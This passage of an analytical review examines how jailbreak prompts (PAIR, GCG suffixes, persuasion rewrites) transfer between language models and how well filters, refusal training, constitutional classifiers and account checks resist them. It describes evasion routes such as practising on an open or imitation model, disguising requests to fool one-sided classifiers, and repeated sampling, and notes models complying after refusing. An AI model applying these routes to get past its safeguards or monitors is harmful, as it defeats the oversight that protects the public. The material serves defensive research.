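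According to the final abstract, increasing similarity "systematically increases transfer". Three pairs with one training run each are limited evidence for "systematically", though the fact that all three moved in the same direction gives it some support.

### Shared data and shared habits

Chao and colleagues attribute transfer to developers training models on similar data. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' explanation, because models that learn from the same text should represent text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues also draw on a broader hypothesis, that models converge on similar representations even when their data and training differ. If that hypothesis is right, jailbreaks could transfer between providers that share little data.

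Under both explanations, persuasive prose should transfer better than optimised strings. Arguments and stories are common in every developer's training data, and models have to represent them well to be useful. An optimised suffix resembles almost nothing in that data, so models have no common way of representing it. But neither explanation accounts for why Vicuna's prompts failed on Llama 2 unless it also includes refusal training.

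The models may instead share habits learned from human feedback. Developers reward helpful answers, and a prompt that gives a respectable reason for asking takes advantage of this. Angell suggested in the talk that persona prompts, which he said include PAIR's prompts and the persuasion rewrites, set a model's helpfulness against its harmlessness. The "parahuman" explanation is similar, though it traces the habits mainly to human writing.

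Shared habits would also make prose attacks transfer better than string attacks. They would explain strong transfer between some dissimilar models, because two models can learn to comply with the same pretexts without having similar internal representations of texts such as recipes and poems. They don't explain why transfer was so consistent between highly similar models. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare models before and after feedback training, but the study includes only finished chat models.

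### Attacks that fit one model too closely

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) start with jailbreaks that fail to transfer. They argue that an attack refined against one model may not work on another because it comes to depend on the quirks of the first model's parameters.

The study's evidence comes from removing words from a prompt and measuring how much the model's reading of the prompt's intent changes. In one example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total influence on Llama 2 7B, the model used to generate it, and drew attention away from the harmful words. On Llama 2 13B, the suffix's share fell to 35%, and the harmful words regained influence. The share of the text that PAIR had added to the same request fell from 67% to 43%. So the influence of PAIR's text also depended on the source model, though somewhat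 less than the suffix's did.

Lin and colleagues generated both kinds of attack on Llama 2 7B and tried them on six other models. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. They also used GPT-3.5 to rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

| Target | GCG, no refusal | PAIR, no refusal | GCG, average harm | PAIR, average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 56.2% | 1.05 | 1.52 |
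| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| Mistral | 96.1% | 81.8% | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 43.3% | 72.1% | 1.53 | 1.77 |

Lin and colleagues point out that PAIR's success rates are much more even across the targets. But many of its successes are answers that neither refuse nor help much. On Llama 2 13B, PAIR avoided a refusal for 56% of requests, yet the average harm score was 1.52, close to the minimum of 1. GCG produced clearly more harmful answers on Vicuna and Mistral. Lin and colleagues also describe a single query as a stricter test, so their main test seems to have allowed more than one query to the target. These figures may therefore not measure pure prompt transfer.

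The target's refusal training explains the suffix results better than its similarity to the source model does. Llama 2 7B and 13B are siblings, so they are presumably among the most similar models in the table. Yet suffixes made on one worked on only 1.4% of requests to the other, compared with 92.3% of requests to the less guarded Vicuna.

Lin and colleagues' account is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better. Refining an attack does make it stronger on its source model, but nobody had refined the prompts in Angell and colleagues' main test against the source model, so a prompt's strength there depended little on that model's quirks.

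### Does prose transfer better than optimised strings?

All these explanations predict that prose jailbreaks transfer better, so confirming this would not help much in choosing between them. The results by strategy do suggest it. Angell and colleagues report in their final version that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, and Angell said in the talk that optimised suffixes also transferred less well.

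These comparisons need a baseline because persona-style prompts were also the most successful overall, and a strategy that works often on every model will seem to transfer well even if the models share no particular weakness. Suppose one strategy works on half of all requests and another on 5%, independently on each model. Half of the first strategy's successes on model A will also succeed on model B, compared with 5% of the second's, so the first appears to transfer ten times as well by chance alone. To find evidence of a shared weakness, researchers would have to compare each strategy's transfer rate with its usual success rate on the target model.

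Ciphers can also fail because the model doesn't understand them. Angell and colleagues give an example in which a model misread a garbled request and gave harmless advice. They attribute the poor transfer of ciphers to quirks of individual models, but transfer would also be poor if models simply couldn't decode them.

Testing a reused suffix can also understate how well the method that produced it works. In a comment thread on *jailbreak steering generalization*, researchers explain that their suffixes had worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna because they had taken existing ones without optimising them again for the model and the request. After they re-optimised the suffixes, their results were consistent with other effective jailbreaks. As with PAIR, reusing a prompt and reapplying the method produced different results.

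Persuasion did well in *SoK*'s comparison of transfer rates, and *SoK* suggests that persuasive prompts rely on strategies that work on models in general. But text can evidently transfer well without being persuasive. The highest average transfer rate, about 43%, belonged to an attack that exploits models' tendency to continue an answer once they have begun it agreeably. Lin and colleagues' own attack adds no argument or story either, yet GPT-4 did not refuse 97.7% of its requests. The success rate fell to 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to confirm that the answer was harmful.

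Being text does seem to help an attack transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks written directly into a model's internal representations worked on that model but failed on others. All language models take text as input, but their internal representations differ. This can't explain why prose would transfer better than an optimised suffix, because both are text.

Researchers also disagree about whether different jailbreaks work in the same way internally. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that an internal correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakened very different classes. They suggest many jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. Angell suspects there are several mechanisms, and that the ones behind persona prompts are more complicated than the ones behind suffixes. If Ball and colleagues are right,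 any advantage prose jailbreaks have must come from how reliably they trigger the common mechanism in different models.

### Prompts built on four small models

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) provides some of the best evidence on prompt transfer. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues wanted a fixed safety test that would still work on models not used to build it. They ran four attack programs, including TAP and Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method, on four small open models, using 200 requests from *HarmBench*. They then used several selection rules to choose 500 of the resulting prompts and sent these to ten other models. The results are averages over those ten.

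| Prompts sent | Share of prompts that worked | Share of requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| TAP only | 52.4% | 66.1% |
| Persuasion only | 69.9% | 76.2% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Prompts that broke the most of the four models | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% |

Persuasion transferred better than the other three attack programs, which also write readable prompts. This suggests that it has some advantage beyond fluency. But the study did not test neutral rewordings for comparison, and Zeng and colleagues' method sometimes softens the question as well as adding persuasion. *HarmBench*'s own version of the persuasive prompts had worked at most about 11% of the time on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so the 69.9% depends heavily on the set-up.

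The 81.8% is the highest success rate per prompt, but selecting the prompts that broke the most models also left out 22.5% of the requests, presumably the harder ones. This selection did no better than a random one on the share of requests with at least one success. Choosing the best prompts for each request is a fairer test, and it still raised the success rate per prompt from 53.1% to 73.3%, so a prompt that has broken several models is evidently more likely to break a new one.

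The origin of the prompts made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test without any Llama models, its success rate on Llama 3.1 70B went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Without Gemma models, the rate on Gemma 2 27B went from 90.2% to 88.6%. If transfer depended mainly on resemblance between models, removing the target's own family should have lowered these rates more. But the test selects for prompts that work on several different models, so it would tend to exclude any that rely on the quirks of one family. Lin and colleagues' account fits this well, and so does the strong transfer between some of Angell and colleagues' dissimilar pairs.

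The exception was a version of Llama 3 8B hardened against jailbreaks, on which only 7% of the prompts worked. Family resemblance did little to help the prompts get past its much stronger defence. (Zhang and colleagues also report a rate above 60% on every held-out model, which is inconsistent with the 7% figure.)

The prompts also worked more than 60% of the time on o1, a closed OpenAI model that has since been replaced. Prompts developed on small open models can therefore carry over to a closed commercial model, at least when its developer has not yet trained it to resist them.

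### Why the result stops at open models

The similarity measure requires access to a model's internal representations, which outsiders don't have for GPT, Claude or Gemini. They can test whether a prompt works on those models, but they can't tell whether a difference in representations contributed to the failure of PAIR's prompts on early Claude models.

The 20 open models may also be a poor guide to current commercial ones. None has more than 70 billion parameters, and none was built to reason at length before answering. If models converge as they improve, leading models from different companies could be more alike than any of the cross-family pairs in the study, and jailbreaks might transfer more easily between them. But differences in refusal training and filters could just as well outweigh that similarity.

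A company could apply the measure to successive versions of its own model without giving anyone else access. Different companies could also compare their models without exchanging weights, because the calculation needs only each model's lists of neighbours for the same harmless prompts. But Angell and colleagues' results suggest that these lists would also help an attacker choose an open model to practise on, so companies have a reason to keep them private.

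## Defences against persuasion and the limits of refusal training

Suppose somebody tells a chat model that they are a nurse and asks for the highest safe dose of a common painkiller. People expect the model to consider this, because a nurse needs a different answer from a worried parent. But the model usually has only the text of the conversation, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. A defence against persuasion has to stop people who lie while still helping those who tell the truth.

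### Claims a model cannot check

If a model ignores users' claims to be nurses, it will over-refuse by turning away real nurses, but if it trusts those claims, it will also help anyone who makes them falsely.

Trusting a user's claim about their job also makes the claim less informative over time. Suppose 100 nurses and ten people who mean harm ask the same question. At first, 80 of the nurses mention their job and only one of the ten pretends to be a nurse. The odds that someone who makes the claim is a nurse are 80 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for everyone who asks. Once word gets round that the claim works, all ten make it and the odds fall to 8 to 1, so someone who claims to be a nurse is now slightly less likely to be one than the average person who asks.

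The painkiller question is easy because the maximum dose is printed on the packet. The model can tell everyone the dose, with the usual warnings, and the user's claim hardly matters. The decision is harder when the answer is not already public and would be useful to a professional but dangerous in other hands. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the police, who may need details of drug smuggling to prevent it.

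More training can't remove this difficulty. If two people send the same text, the model's answers to both come from the same distribution, however its developer trained it. Training can change how much weight the model gives to a claim, but it can't enable the model to distinguish the person who is lying from the one who isn't.

### Early defences against PAIR and PAP

Many early defences assumed that an attack would contain strange or fragile text. Chao and colleagues tested two of them against PAIR and GCG. A perplexity filter blocks statistically unusual prompts. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and uses the majority outcome, because an optimised suffix tends to stop working when a few of its characters change.

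| Target | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Both defences eliminated nearly all of GCG's successes. PAIR kept a much larger share of its successes on Vicuna and GPT-4, but lost most of them on GPT-3.5. The filter's result on GPT-3.5 is odd, because a perplexity filter examines only the prompt and should work equally well whichever model is behind it. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were presumably written more strangely than those that worked on Vicuna.

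Chao and colleagues found all the PAIR prompts on undefended models and then replayed them against the defended ones. An attacker who ran PAIR against the defended model could keep searching until a prompt got through, so these figures probably overstate how well the defences worked.

Zeng and colleagues tested defences against their persuasive prompts, leaving out perplexity filters because the prompts are fluent. The first two columns of figures show the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, with up to ten passes through the forty techniques. The last column shows GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of how well a model handles ordinary conversations.

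| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrase the prompt | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Break words into unusual tokens | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt telling the model to resist persuasion | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summarise the prompt with GPT-4 | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summarise it with a model trained for the task | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The system prompt offered the best trade-off, cutting the attack success rate on GPT-4 by more than half while lowering helpfulness by only 0.12 points. The trained summariser was far more effective, but it lowered helpfulness by more than two points.

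The summariser reduces a prompt to its core request. This removes emotional appeals and leaves a plain request, which GPT-4 normally refuses. But it may also remove useful context, such as the fact that the user is a nurse. The summariser therefore comes close to ignoring context altogether. MT-bench measures only part of this drawback, since it isn't designed to test how a model treats people with a good reason for asking about something sensitive.

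Zeng and colleagues trained the summariser on pairs of plain requests and persuasive prompts from their own rewriter, so it should do well against that rewriter. It also cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 54% to 6%, which suggests that the defence generalises beyond the rewriter's prompts.

### Input filters against newer models

Pratap and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with six defences and six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. Without any defence, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With each of the five defences designed for single prompts, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%. In 11 of the 30 combinations of these five defences with the six models, the success rate was higher than with no defence.

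The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials, yet with it the measured success rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. A filter that flags nothing can't change the success rate, so the rates must vary a good deal for other reasons. This casts doubt on the study's most striking result, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising the success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues call that increase statistically significant, but it is hardly larger than the change on Phi-4 with the perplexity filter. The finding that these defences give no dependable protection is much more reliable.

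Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' assumptions. Erasing the end of a prompt helps if the attack is in a suffix, but a persuasive prompt has no attack suffix to erase. Rewriting a prompt while preserving its meaning also preserves the persuasion. Zeng and colleagues' summariser avoided this problem only because it discarded some of the meaning.

The sixth defence monitored whole conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those, compared with 15% of the conversations without a jailbreak. *Guarding the Guardrails* offers an explanation for such failures. Many filters learn from examples labelled by type of harm, but the early messages in a gradual attack contain no harm to label.

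The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of filter. Four of the six models refused all 100 single prompts without a filter. That resistance did not always carry over to conversations, where attacks on two of the four succeeded 76% of the time (DeepSeek-R1) and 5% of the time (OLMo 3.1).

Pratap and colleagues tested only defences that people can add to the input of a model they run themselves. Companies that train and host their own models have other options.

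### More refusal training

The most direct defence is to train the model to refuse persuasive versions of harmful requests. Programs such as PAIR can produce training examples with little effort, and Chao and colleagues suggest using PAIR for this purpose.

The best recent evidence that such training works is that GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier GPT models, even against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this improvement came from persuasive examples. A clean experiment would train two copies of a model, one with such examples and one without, and then run a new persuasion attack on both. None of the studies discussed so far did this.

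There is also evidence that refusal training can be too narrow. Between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, handwritten jailbreaks almost stopped working, but the success rate of persuasive prompts fell by only about a quarter. Whatever OpenAI did to stop handwritten jailbreaks gave little protection against persuasion.

Making a model resist persuasion usually makes it refuse more harmless requests too, as happened with Lu and colleagues' small models. Large developers' models now have this problem much less often with ordinary requests. Claude Fable 5 resisted nearly all of Franco's persuasive prompts and refused almost none of Anthropic's harmless test requests. Filters may account for part of that resistance, but a deployed system can evidently resist persuasion without broadly refusing harmless requests.

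Tests of harmless requests can still miss the harm to people who truthfully explain why they are asking. A model that has seen many false credentials in training may learn to treat a credential next to a sensitive question as a warning sign. An honest nurse would then be more likely to get an answer if she didn't mention her job. The Wharton experiments offer slight evidence of this, since several of their neutral framings got less compliance than the plain request apparently did. To measure the problem, a developer would need to compare refusal rates on pairs of legitimate requests, with and without a true explanation.

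### Reasoning about a written policy

Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and gives it the relevant part of the safety policy along with each request. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can read the policy scores the model's answers.

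The method suits defence against persuasion in principle, because a policy can specify how to treat unverified claims. For example, it could allow more technical language for a user who claims a medical credential, but never instructions for a poison. The model can also use its reasoning to identify the actual request within a prompt's story. In OpenAI's published example, its o1 model decodes an encoded harmful request and recognises the attempt to trick it.

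OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that look harmful. Improving at both is more impressive than improving at one, since a developer can always make a model more robust by having it refuse more. But all four models are now obsolete, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including its ability to reason.

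The effect of reasoning by itself is also uncertain. Turning on reasoning halved the success of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on one Grok model, but persuasion still raised compliance in all three reasoning models in the main Wharton study.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of deliberative alignment on open models. They fine-tuned six student models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning about safety from reasoning models that served as teachers. The students learned to reason in the same style but still gave some unsafe answers, which resembled their answers before fine-tuning. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The largest student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

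When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, a large share of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. They see this as room for improvement, but an attacker can also exploit it. If a model answers safely 75% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who asks eight times has a 90% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.75⁸).

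Their own remedy generates eight answers and keeps the one that least resembles the original student's internal representations. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak tests. It also lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11% respectively, more than the "minimal loss" in the abstract suggests. The model also has to generate eight answers for every one it returns.

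These student models learned from other models' reasoning, while OpenAI trained its models on their own reasoning and used far more reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's products. But they show that a model can learn to write the right kind of reasoning without reliably acting on it.

### Separate classifiers

A company can also put a second model between the chat model and the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generates many examples of permitted and forbidden content, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the chat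 model writes it and can stop it at any word.

A separate classifier has a clear advantage against persuasion. Even if a user persuades the chat model to answer, the classifier still checks the answer for forbidden content, whatever the user's reason for wanting it. The classifier is itself a language model, though, and government testers found that false claims could mislead early versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company has fixed this weakness.

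Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

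Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, although people often quote that figure alongside these modest increases.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found weaknesses. Testers attacking their version of it found four strategies that got answers to all the target questions with at least half the normal detail. Some attackers disguised their requests or the answers so that a classifier reading only one side of the conversation would miss them. Two of the disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test, from 74% to 49%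 and 32%.

The newer designs read each answer together with the prompt. To save money, the final system first uses a probe, a simple formula that uses the chat model's internal activations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Only about 5.5% of traffic then goes to a full classifier.

In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

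| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system costs much less to run, but its gain in robustness is less certain than it looks because it also faced the fewest attacks. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Most of the apparent improvement in refusal rate came before Cunningham and colleagues introduced any new ideas. They compare the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported,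 but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. This is good evidence that the system is robust, but it could still be broken later. No one found a universal jailbreak during the bounty programme for its two-stage predecessor either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme later broke that system with substantial effort and automated tools.

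A refusal rate of one query in 2,000 is negligible for most users, but the mistaken refusals probably fall mainly on people who work in the relevant sciences. If a hypothetical 1% of traffic concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell there, one in 20 of those queries would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

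These tests all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The subject suits a classifier because few people have a legitimate need for the forbidden details, so it can block them for everyone, whatever reason the user gives. Fraud and psychological manipulation are much harder to handle this way because the same description of how a scam works can help either a criminal or a potential victim.

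### Checks on the account

Identity checks can supply information that the conversation lacks. A hospital could confirm that an account belongs to a nurse, and the model could then give that account more detailed answers without relying on what the user types. Verified users may still have bad intentions, but they have more to lose by lying because their names are on file.

Monitoring can limit repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, suspending an account after ten attempts, rather than allowing the 90 that PAIR uses, cuts the attacker's chance of at least one success from about 60% to under 10%. The attacker can open another account, so monitoring works better with identity checks.

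Transfer weakens defences that rely on a provider noticing repeated failed attempts. An attacker who practises on an open model and sends the provider only the prompts that worked there will produce few suspicious failures. Where providers watch for such failures, at least, prompt transfer is therefore more dangerous than one would expect from its modest success rates.

The evidence for account-level measures is the weakest of the four. The experiments discussed so far tested attacks on models or filters, and none measured how many attacks an identity check or a suspension would have prevented. These measures also reduce users' privacy, and people without the right documents or employer get worse answers. As Pratap and colleagues point out, models that people run on their own computers have no provider watching for abuse, so account-level measures can't protect those models.

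### Can refusal training be enough?

Angell and colleagues argue that safeguards in a model's weights have a weakness that strengthening them cannot fix, and that the underlying flaw is in how models represent text. In their experiments, training one model to imitate another on harmless requests made jailbreaks transfer better from the imitator to the original. An attacker could make such a copy of a commercial model without sending it a harmful request, then develop jailbreaks on the copy in private. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers, which a company can inspect and update separately, and which only have to check an answer instead of producing a safe one.

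The practical advice is sensible, but the argument is overstated. Jailbreaks transferred better after imitation, but that doesn't show they would keep succeeding however the developer trained the target, and the study didn't vary the safety training.

Anthropic's probe also raises a difficulty for the idea that the flaw is in the representations. The probe only adds up the chat model's activations with fixed weights. Yet on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The information that the exchange was harmful must therefore have been present in the chat model's activations, including in cases where the model went on to comply. In those cases, the representations seem to have been good enough, but the model did not use them to refuse.

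This argument has two limits. The probe reads the answer as well as the prompt, and recognising a harmful answer already under way may be easier than predicting one from the prompt. The attackers who produced the 7,000 examples also weren't trying to fool this probe.

The differences between models are the best evidence that training can make them resist these attacks. Llama 2 resisted almost all of the prompts that PAIR developed against Vicuna, despite sharing Vicuna's pretraining. The hardened version of Llama 3 resisted most prompts that broke other models, and OpenAI restored the refusals that SecureBio found missing from an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Training could not have made such large differences if weaknesses in shared representations determined whether attacks succeed.

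But training has not made any model immune. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way round the safeguards of every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes another universal jailbreak, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. These tests covered the safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much of the protection came from training and how much from the filters.

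Combining refusal training with a classifier that checks the model's answers is attractive. If the model gives in to 5% of attempts, the classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers, and the failures are independent, roughly 0.25% of attempts would succeed.

| Safeguards | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 5% | 90 | 99% |
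| Training and classifier | 0.25% | 90 | 20% |
| Training, classifier and suspension | 0.25% | 10 | 2.5% |

In practice, failures of the model and the classifier are not independent, since a prompt that disguises a request well may get past both. The true benefit would therefore be smaller, but the model's training would still matter. If the model complied with 50% of attempts instead of 5%, the attacker would succeed 90% of the time in the second row and 22% in the third.

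Whether refusal training is enough depends on how much harm its failures cause. A model that occasionally gives in to a determined user who wants insults or a one-sided essay may be acceptable, and stricter filters could do more harm than good. But even one complete answer to a request for help with a biological weapon may be too many, and no published result suggests that refusal training alone could prevent that.

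### Failed refusals and bad values

The experiments don't support treating a successful jailbreak as proof that a model has bad underlying values. A pharmacist who fills a convincing forged prescription has made a mistake, but we wouldn't infer that she wants people to misuse drugs. Similarly, if a model gives sensitive information to someone who falsely claims to be a nurse, and the answer would have been right for a real nurse, the problem may be that it believes people too easily.

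Some jailbreaks work without making the model believe something false. A model can write a villain's lines without treating the story as true, and it can identify a request as harmful and answer anyway. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which correctly identified harmful prompts and leaned strongly towards refusal through most of their reasoning. That tendency dropped sharply just before they began the answer. Some of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive prompts were similarly inconsistent, giving a refusal or warning and then the forbidden content.

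This looks more like a failure to act on a judgement than a settled wish to do harm. Pathmanathan and Huang's results support this reading, because their student models' unsafe answers resembled those of the model before safety training. Earlier behaviour that the training did not fully replace would explain that pattern without any hidden goal. But none of these studies was designed to test for hidden goals, so they can't rule them out.

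A low attack success rate is equally poor evidence of good values. A classifier can block every harmful answer without making the chat model behind it any less likely to produce one. A model that refused everything would also pass every jailbreak test. To learn about a model's values, researchers would have to study what it does when nobody is attacking it, for example whether it causes harm that no user asked for, or behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is monitoring it.

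Jailbreaks matter for alignment if alignment means that a system reliably does what its developers intend. If a persuasive story gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, the developer has failed to get the intended behaviour. That failure gives some reason to doubt other behaviour trained in the same way, such as honesty or staying within instructions. How much doubt is unclear, because persuasion attacks on refusals test only one trained behaviour, against an opponent who is free to lie.
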